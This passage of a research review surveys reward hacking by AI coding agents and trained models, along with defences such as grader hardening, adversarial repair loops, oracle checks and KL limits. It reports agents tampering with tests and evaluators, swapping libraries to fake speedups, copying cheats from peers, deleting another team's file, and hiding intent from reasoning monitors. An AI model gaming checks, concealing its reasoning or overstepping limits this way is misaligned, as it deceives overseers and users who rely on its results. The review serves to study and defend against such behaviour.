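Deliberate searches give better evidence when researchers choose their targets in advance and report every result. Zhou and colleagues report how many programs they tested and how many weaknesses they found. Georgiev and colleagues list all 67 of their problems, including those on which AlphaEvolve did badly. But to calculate a rate of exploitation, a reader would also need to know how many versions of each scorer the team tried and how many of them AlphaEvolve exploited.

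It is also hard to know how well one target represents others. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. If they were right, their successful attack suggests that many other AI systems have similar weaknesses. But they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and recommend trying the same attack on strong AI systems in other games and settings.

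## Observations of coding agents and their graders

The evolved program that deleted its expected answers got full marks because it could reach the files that its score depended on. Coding agents often have the same kind of access. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and looks at the results, with little human supervision, until it hands in its work. Developers usually grade one as follows:

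1. They prepare a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, that holds a software project and a description of the task, such as a bug report.
2. The agent works in the container, often for many steps, and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. A grading program runs tests on the changed code, sometimes in the same container.
4. If the tests pass, the agent gets credit, either as a benchmark score or as a reward in RLVR.

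A programming contestant normally uploads a program to a judge on another computer and has no other access to it. A coding agent may be able to read or rewrite the tests, change the settings they run under, or find the answer online. Gupta and Joshi list access to the grader as one of four sources of error in training, along with wrong reference answers, mistakes in extracting an answer, and flaws in the checker.

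The failure region is no longer fixed when an agent can rewrite its own tests, because the agent can enlarge the region until any program passes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to do this failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. It ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of its problems.

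### Reports from 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking, including in long software tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes a smaller test of five models in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's tasks. The results agreed with METR's. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, and small changes in wording made a large difference.

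Some agents looked up the answer instead of attacking the grader. NIST, the US standards agency, found this risk in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source projects. The projects' developers have since fixed those bugs, so an agent that can reach a newer version of the code can copy the fix. On Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks, NIST found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 using a solution from the internet, one case of o3 doing so, and none for nine other models.

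In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the production training of its own models. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites it as evidence that hacking learned in real coding environments generalizes to broader misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend). If so, a weak test suite can do harm well beyond programming. Zhang's leaky MBPP tests did little harm even to the models' programming, but those models showed no sign of deliberate tricks.

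### Changing what a speed test measures

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark that asks agents to make real software faster. An agent succeeds if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speedup. GSO's developers found that agents often improved the measurement without improving the software:

- o3 made the benchmark load a different copy of the numerical library NumPy, to which it had added its own fast functions. The benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.
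- GPT-5 replaced a mathematical function with a table of stored answers that covered only the type of number some tests used.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced a check of a whole list with a check of three of its elements. The new code returned wrong data for some lists that the tests didn't include.
- A Gemini model removed a feature that took time to run and that no test checked.

To count such cases, the developers gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric, and took a majority vote over several verdicts. They tuned the method by checking hundreds of the detected hacks by hand. On average, about 30% of attempts were hacks, and 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% also met the speed requirement, but excluding the hacks still moved o3 from second place to sixth.

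### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench tests

Rajan measured how many of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks would accept a wrong patch from an attacker deliberately trying to write one. The attacker, an AI model, saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan ran each patch in its task's own container, then compared the passing patches with the correct fix on 6 to 12 inputs.

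| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a patch that behaves differently in some other situation may be a valid alternative. Some passing patches were fitted closely to the tests. One skipped the fix whenever the test's own functions called the code, and another worked only for the file names in the test.

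Gupta and Joshi quote earlier figures from this audit, 18.4% of tasks with a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. Rajan's first version gave 28.6%, but it counted three tasks on which every passing "wrong" patch was the correct fix or equivalent to it. When Sonnet 5.5 worked without seeing the fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the real fix, although the model had been trying to avoid solving the problem. Memory of a public benchmark may partly explain this. But when a bug needs only a small repair, the shortest patch that passes may also be the right one, so an optimizer can find a correct fix before it finds a wrong patch that passes.

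The 49 tasks came from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, and models from a single company wrote both the attacks and the comparisons. The rates could be quite different for other projects.

Test suites can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. When the tests reject every natural solution to a task, only code fitted to the tests earns credit.

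### From possible exploits to submitted patches

Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026. On most tasks, Sonnet 5.5 made one attempt without seeing the tests and another after seeing them. Rajan counted a pass as a successful attack only if the patch then failed an extra test, or a corrected grader, that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
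|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

One of the two Terminal-Bench 4.1 exploits was a Lean proof that avoided the kernel's check. Independent checkers exist to catch this kind of flaw.

These numbers measure what the tests permit when a model sets out to cheat. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE to see what agents submit when they are trying to do well. On a stated requirement, 542 patches behaved differently from the reference, but most of the differences were harmless or hard to judge. Three AI reviews agreed that 12 patches, or 0.9%, were wrong, which is a lower bound. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method. Another audit tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, though its audit used different models, attempts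 and rules.

Training data also contains wrong patches. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 attempts by an earlier agent, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 attempts whose patches weren't identical to the correct fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how two reviewers' verdicts were combined. One patch checked for the random numbers that the test used and returned the answers from a built-in table. In two other public training sets, 5.4% and 2.3% of the attempts checked were wrong fixes. No person reviewed these verdicts, and Rajan doesn't estimate how much the wrong fixes harmed the trained models.

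Some graders for the scientific tasks had flaws that were hard to reach. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran them through the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Yet an agent told to look for weaknesses, with up to an hour per task, passed none of the 61 tasks it finished, which included four of the five with loose graders. Its instructions barred it from reading the tests or tampering with the grading, so an agent without those limits might do better.

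### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

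OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. But models from the same developer can differ widely. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out within a week of each other.

A model with a low average cheating rate can still cause many incidents when people run agents millions of times. It can also cheat nearly every time in one particular scenario, since the published rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

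Reports from ordinary work show that agents also cheat outside tests, but not how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one.

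### How one discovery spreads

An agent that sees another agent's cheat doesn't have to discover it independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

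Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labeled to show what the tests had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

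In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and no human had planted a cheat. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because it seems permitted or because it shows them a method that works. They copied the same code more often when the record labelled it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. But rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating, which supports the second. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

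Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six others, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

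The habit did not extend to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

These experiments suggest that one agent's rare discovery can spread through a group. Suppose an agent working alone finds a certain exploit once in 10,000 attempts. A thousand agents making one attempt each would probably miss it. But if one of them finds it and the others can read its accepted code, all of them can use it on their next attempt. Vaid's agents worked on tasks that honest code couldn't pass, so copying may be less common where an honest solution also earns credit.

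### Shortcuts missing from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use a second model to check it for signs of cheating. An OpenAI paper from March 2025 reported that such a monitor could detect reward hacking in coding tasks. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. According to Vaid's summary, agents under strong optimization kept hacking but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. The monitor had become another validator, and training produced work that it wrongly accepted.

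A model can also start concealing its hacking when developers penalize only its final actions, not its reasoning. Vaid cites 2026 work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which this happened and the concealed hacking carried over to tasks the model had not seen.

For the same reason, a measured cheating rate can fall because the cheating has become harder to detect. Rates based on what an agent did, such as those from Rajan's comparisons of running code, are less prone to this problem than rates based on what it wrote.

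### Disagreement about what counts as a hack

Some apparent hacks may be fair readings of vague instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. The instructions described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win earned credit. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

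Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. With this definition, which didn't mention engines or forbid any tool, Astra played five games without using the engine and lost them all. Just replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence that the model knowingly broke a rule, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

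In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that a model that needs such exact wording is itself dangerous. Hoang could try 41 versions of the prompt and see which worked, but someone using an agent for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. The experiment is also small and covers only one model. Astra didn't mention the engine, which counts somewhat against an innocent reading but doesn't rule one out.

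Part of the dispute goes away if reward hacking is defined by the gap between the proxy and the true reward, rather than by intent. The evaluators wanted to measure chess skill, and a win by the engine didn't measure it, so the original games were reward hacking however Astra interpreted the instructions. Whether the model knowingly broke a rule is a separate question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

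Some agents cheat even after an explicit ban, so vague wording can't explain every case. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as finding published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. With a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

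*When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a student project that gave four models an impossible sorting task. The agents often hacked the tests despite a ban, and often acknowledged that this was dishonest. Clearer instructions seem to remove a large part of the behaviour, but the hacking that remains is harder to attribute to misunderstanding.

Careful reviewers may disagree about whether a particular patch is reward hacking. In GSO, GPT-5 used a table of stored answers that was correct for the numbers it covered, and programmers use such tables legitimately. GSO's developers concede that what counts as reward hacking can be surprisingly ambiguous. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI detector that caught hacks better when it compared ten attempts at once, but still did poorly on hacks that depend on the meaning of the code.

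### Capability, willingness and grader quality

A cheating rate depends on at least three things: how often the grader has an exploitable flaw, how often the agent can find and exploit it, and how often the agent chooses to. Suppose two agents both cheat in 10% of runs, but the first finds a flaw in one run out of ten and always uses it, while the second finds one in every run and uses it one time in ten. If both got better at finding flaws, the first would cheat much more often and the second would still cheat in 10% of runs. A table of their current cheating rates would not show this difference.

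Greater capability can also raise or lower the rate of cheating. A more capable agent finds more flaws, but it also solves more tasks honestly and so has less to gain from exploiting those flaws. The low rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Gray Swan's test could come from better training against cheating, greater skill at the tasks, or both.

Researchers can separate capability from willingness by changing one at a time. Rajan told both attackers, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5, to cheat and gave them the same tests, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% mostly reflects capability. Kouremetis kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the instructions, so the fall to 8.5% mostly reflects willingness. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a working cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. It clearly understood the flaw, so inability is an unlikely explanation for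 its not cheating. That result may not carry over to other settings or versions. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Benchmark scores have the same problem. Rajan compared results from 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to exist because some tasks are easier to pass by any route, not because the submitted agents exploited weak tests. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had produced any passing patch, right or wrong. After pooling three attack runs and comparing hackable tasks only with other passable ones, Rajan still found a modest difference that chance would produce about 1.4% of the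 time.

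## Tests of repairs and restraints

Developers can repair a validator to remove failure regions, restrain the optimizer to make it less likely to reach them, or watch for signs that it has reached them. Researchers have rarely tried these remedies during training, where they matter most. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

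### Keeping agents away from the grader

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. In the ordinary set-up, agents could read the grading script and other files about the task, as they can in many public benchmarks. The hardened version restricted file access, required a strict output format, checked each step and randomized intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

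Some of these changes removed flaws completely. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman took the file away, o3 solved the task honestly.

The agents in this test were trying to complete their tasks, and nobody had told them to attack the grader or trained them against the hardened version, so the result is weaker evidence about what a determined search would find. Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete honestly without changing the available exploits, and all 13 models cheated more. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

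### Repairs that only looked successful

Gupta and Joshi cite an automated loop reported to have repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Rajan, who built the loop, has since withdrawn that result. The count relied on an AI judge's assessment that each new test would block the exploit, and Rajan later ran the tests to check whether they did.

Three of the 11 tasks had no real exploit to repair. In the run that allows the cleanest comparison, the judge counted seven of the other eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. No version of the loop repaired more than two tasks. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct fix.

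Rajan now counts a repair only if the new test accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong patch. Under this rule, the loop produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one set of training data. Each of these tests blocks the patch it was written for, but other wrong patches may still pass.

Human repairs can also leave many flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacks, described earlier, still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

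### Repeated attack and repair

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used three AI agents to repair graders:

1. A hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the grader to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.
4. The hacker attacks the new version, until it finds nothing more or the budget runs out.

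Gemini 3 Flash both hacked the graders and fixed them, and stronger models then attacked the fixed versions. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors and one small grader scores every task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful hacks fell from 76% to zero. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, which are more varied, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first moved the grader into a separate sandbox and copied in only the files it needed. They then ran a similar loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the hacker. The table shows how the graders performed against a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

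| Stage | Successful attacks, grader hidden | Successful attacks, grader visible | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

When Opus 5 could read the grader, the first two rounds of repairs lowered its success rate by 19 points, and the next thirteen lowered it by only 14. Repeating the repairs still helped because each one exposed further flaws. A single round of validated repairs, based on up to 15 attacks collected beforehand, left the rate at 83.3%.

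Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Terra to harden KernelBench. Without access to the grader, Opus 5's attack success rate fell to zero, much as in the earlier study. But when Opus 5 could read the grader, it still succeeded 81.1% of the time. The hardened grader therefore still had flaws, but they were hard to find without reading its code. A model in training doesn't normally see its grader's code, but it may learn a good deal about the grader from millions of rewards.

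Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the grader. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the grader can't check whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### Why a clean search does not bound the next one

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) also tested a repair in *AdvJudge-Zero*, the study of an AI judge in which five of ten training runs collapsed. They searched for inputs that judges wrongly accept, then retrained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 10,000 examples that included some of them. They used the original and retrained judges to train a small model on mathematics problems, with ten runs for each judge. With the retrained judge, average false accepts fell from 655 per run to 42, out of 8,000 answers, and no run collapsed into false accepts. On a second set of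 problems, the repair reduced such collapses from three runs in ten to none.

The repair also worked on inputs that the search had not targeted. Most of the original judge's false accepts were empty answers that the model had discovered during training, and the retrained judge accepted very few of them.

Li and colleagues retrained another judge, Omni-Judge, and searched its own output for new inputs that might fool it. None of the 50 they tried did. But on inputs from a new search of two other models, its false-accept rate was 12.25%, or 31% if it had been retrained on a less varied set of examples. Gupta and Joshi report a range of 8.75% to 31% for the retrained judges. The collapses and these remaining false accepts involve different judges, so nobody has shown that training would find the remaining ones.

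If a search makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Fifty failures give a limit of about 6%, and a thousand give 0.3%. This limit applies only to further attempts by the same search on the same validator. It doesn't carry over to a different searcher, whose attempts come from a different distribution, or to a validator that has since been repaired again.

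Repairing the flaws a searcher finds also makes that searcher a poor test of the repaired system, because the remaining flaws are the ones it tends to miss. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiment, the hacker couldn't see the grader and the tasks didn't share repairs. The hacker ran out of exploits after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the repaired grader and succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

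More examples don't necessarily make a better repair. Before retraining, Omni-Judge accepted 30% of attacks from other model families. When Li and colleagues retrained it on ten varied attacks, it accepted 4%. When they instead used 50 attacks, most of them of two types, it accepted 99.9%. They ran each setting only once, and a Qwen judge showed no such effect, but the result is a good reason to test repairs on unfamiliar attacks.

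### Occasional checks by an oracle

A developer can keep a flawed verifier but use a trusted one, called an oracle, at some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the oracle was used every 10 steps, models that would have plateaued learned more slowly than normal but still reached roughly normal accuracy. Preventing collapse required the oracle every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

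The training algorithm may explain why preventing collapse takes such frequent checks. On an oracle step, training makes a wrong answer that contains the trigger less likely only if another answer in its group is right. Once every answer is wrong, they all earn zero reward and the model learns nothing from the oracle. The checks therefore have to come while the model can still solve some of the problems. Checking every second step also halves the trigger's average reward, which fits the earlier finding that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked half the time.

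Choosing carefully which problems to check can reduce how many need checking. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which the model's own majority answer served as the answer key. Obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Developers usually use a flawed verifier because a better one costs too much, so an oracle that must run on half of all training steps is often impractical. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in about 150 verifiers for robots. High scores were less informative about the task when checks were cheaper and could be made earlier and more often.

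### Early stopping and KL limits

Stopping training early works only if the developer knows when to stop. In studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, one group of models settled into giving empty answers within about 170 steps, while another model's reward diverged from its true performance at around step 450. In a third study, models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge, and never exploited two of the eight biases. No fixed number of steps would have worked for all of these runs.

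The verifier's own score can't show a developer when to stop training, because it usually keeps rising. The developer needs a separate measure of true performance, even if it is too expensive to use as the reward. Early stopping can save the gains made so far, but it gives up those that a better grader would allow. Stopping Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model at its peak would have avoided its later decline under the weak grader, but the model trained with the stronger grader scored higher and was still improving.

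A KL penalty has a different drawback, because it lowers the accuracy a policy can reach when the verifier makes errors. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of right ones, so that J, the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is 0.4. Without a penalty, training should still favour right answers and eventually reach high accuracy. With a penalty of β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). If 1% of answers are right at first and β is 0.1, accuracy rises to about 36%, compared with 99.6% for a perfect verifier. Training for longer doesn't help, because a larger penalty would outweigh any further gain in reward.

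Losses of this kind occur in real runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random errors reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty. The study had also switched off clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty can't account for the whole loss.

KL limits therefore suit a model that already solves many of its tasks, because it can improve without changing much. When the model can almost never solve a task, a limit tight enough to keep it from reaching rare failures may also keep it from reaching the right answers, as with the quantilizer.

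### Detecting and discouraging exploits

Detecting a failure does not remove it, but developers can use detection to change what training reinforces. Gupta and Joshi's method looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts. They applied it to Phi-4-mini, the small model that had learned to overwrite its evaluator. When they reduced the learning signal from answers that showed the pattern, the model's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its answers left the cheating rate at 72.3%. The test covered a single exploit, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

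Instructions are easier to apply, but their effect varies widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and classified 57.1% of their runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results reduced this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Kouremetis had more success with an explicit list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of failure.

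### The price of strictness

Automated repairs can stop a grader from accepting attacks by making it reject nearly everything. In their KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues checked each repair against a single reference solution. The final grader blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest attempt by two strong models, because the repairs had disabled a standard programming tool that the reference solution did not use. Relaxing two of the defences raised the pass rate for honest attempts to at least 92% and still let no attacks through.

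On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though an AI solver tested each repair. The share fell much less for Zeng and colleagues, who also replayed known good solutions and reviewed each change. Their graders accepted 91.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts with these checks and 71.2% without any of them, though the unchecked graders stopped slightly more attacks.

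Rule-based mathematics checkers show the same trade-off in ordinary use. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

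These errors slow training and can lower the final result. In one study, researchers added a small AI model that re-examined only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised performance by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But they did not report how often this second check accepted wrong answers, so it may have introduced a new failure mode.

Models can also learn to avoid false rejects, for example by answering in Chinese when a checker rejects correct answers in English. False accepts usually do more damage. When researchers compared two random error patterns with the same J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts. Some extra strictness is therefore worthwhile. But if a validator rejects most honest solutions to a hard task, cheating becomes relatively more rewarding, and Thaman's results suggest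 that agents will cheat more.

### Can patching keep up?

One AI researcher argued in August 2026 that patching must eventually fail, for three reasons. First, long tasks give agents too many possible actions for people to find and block every unwanted route to a reward. Second, AI systems' ability to search is growing much faster than people's ability to make repairs. Third, although using AI to find flaws would help, a model could still get endless information about what the verifier rewards, while the verifier has only limited information about what people want.

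The researcher proposes designing training more like a legal system, in which every participant can make mistakes and has incentives to report them:

- An agent can appeal if a task is impossible or its grader is wrong, but it must provide evidence.
- After finishing, the agent reports any cheating, and training rewards honest reports separately from the task so that confessing costs nothing.
- The verifier keeps a record of past exploits and writes new tests for them.
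- More expensive judges settle disputes and audit a random sample of cases, with people as the final authority.

Agents would also have to state how likely each appeal is to succeed. Their penalty would be the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Exaggerating would therefore increase an agent's expected penalty. For example, an agent that thinks its chance is 50% expects a penalty of 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.41 if it reports 90%.

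The researcher calls these ideas speculative and accepts that an agent could still deceive the final judge. The goal is to make cheating harder than doing the work. Nobody has tested the whole system. Vaid's experiments offer some support for appeals, because in them Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test instead of copying a cheat.

The opposing view is that each repair leaves one fewer flaw. This view is most convincing for a small validator with a precise specification. Developers can spend years repairing the same code or proving it correct, as they have with CompCert, and can add an independent proof kernel to catch some of the remaining errors. Repairs can also help when flaws are concentrated in a few places. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's study would remove about half the false accepts.

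Defenders can use growing search power too, so it doesn't settle the argument either. As in the fuzzing example, the number of rare bugs left for an optimizer may depend on the ratio of its search to the defenders', not on the total amount. Zeng and colleagues showed that a weaker model can make a stronger one's attacks much less successful. But defenders must search in the right places, and Opus 5's success when it could read the graders shows how much they can miss.

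Training collections are a harder problem because developers keep adding tasks, each with its own grader and flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their training environments before the run but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code as their agents improved. Even if every repair is permanent, the number of flaws can grow when developers add new graders faster than they can repair old ones.
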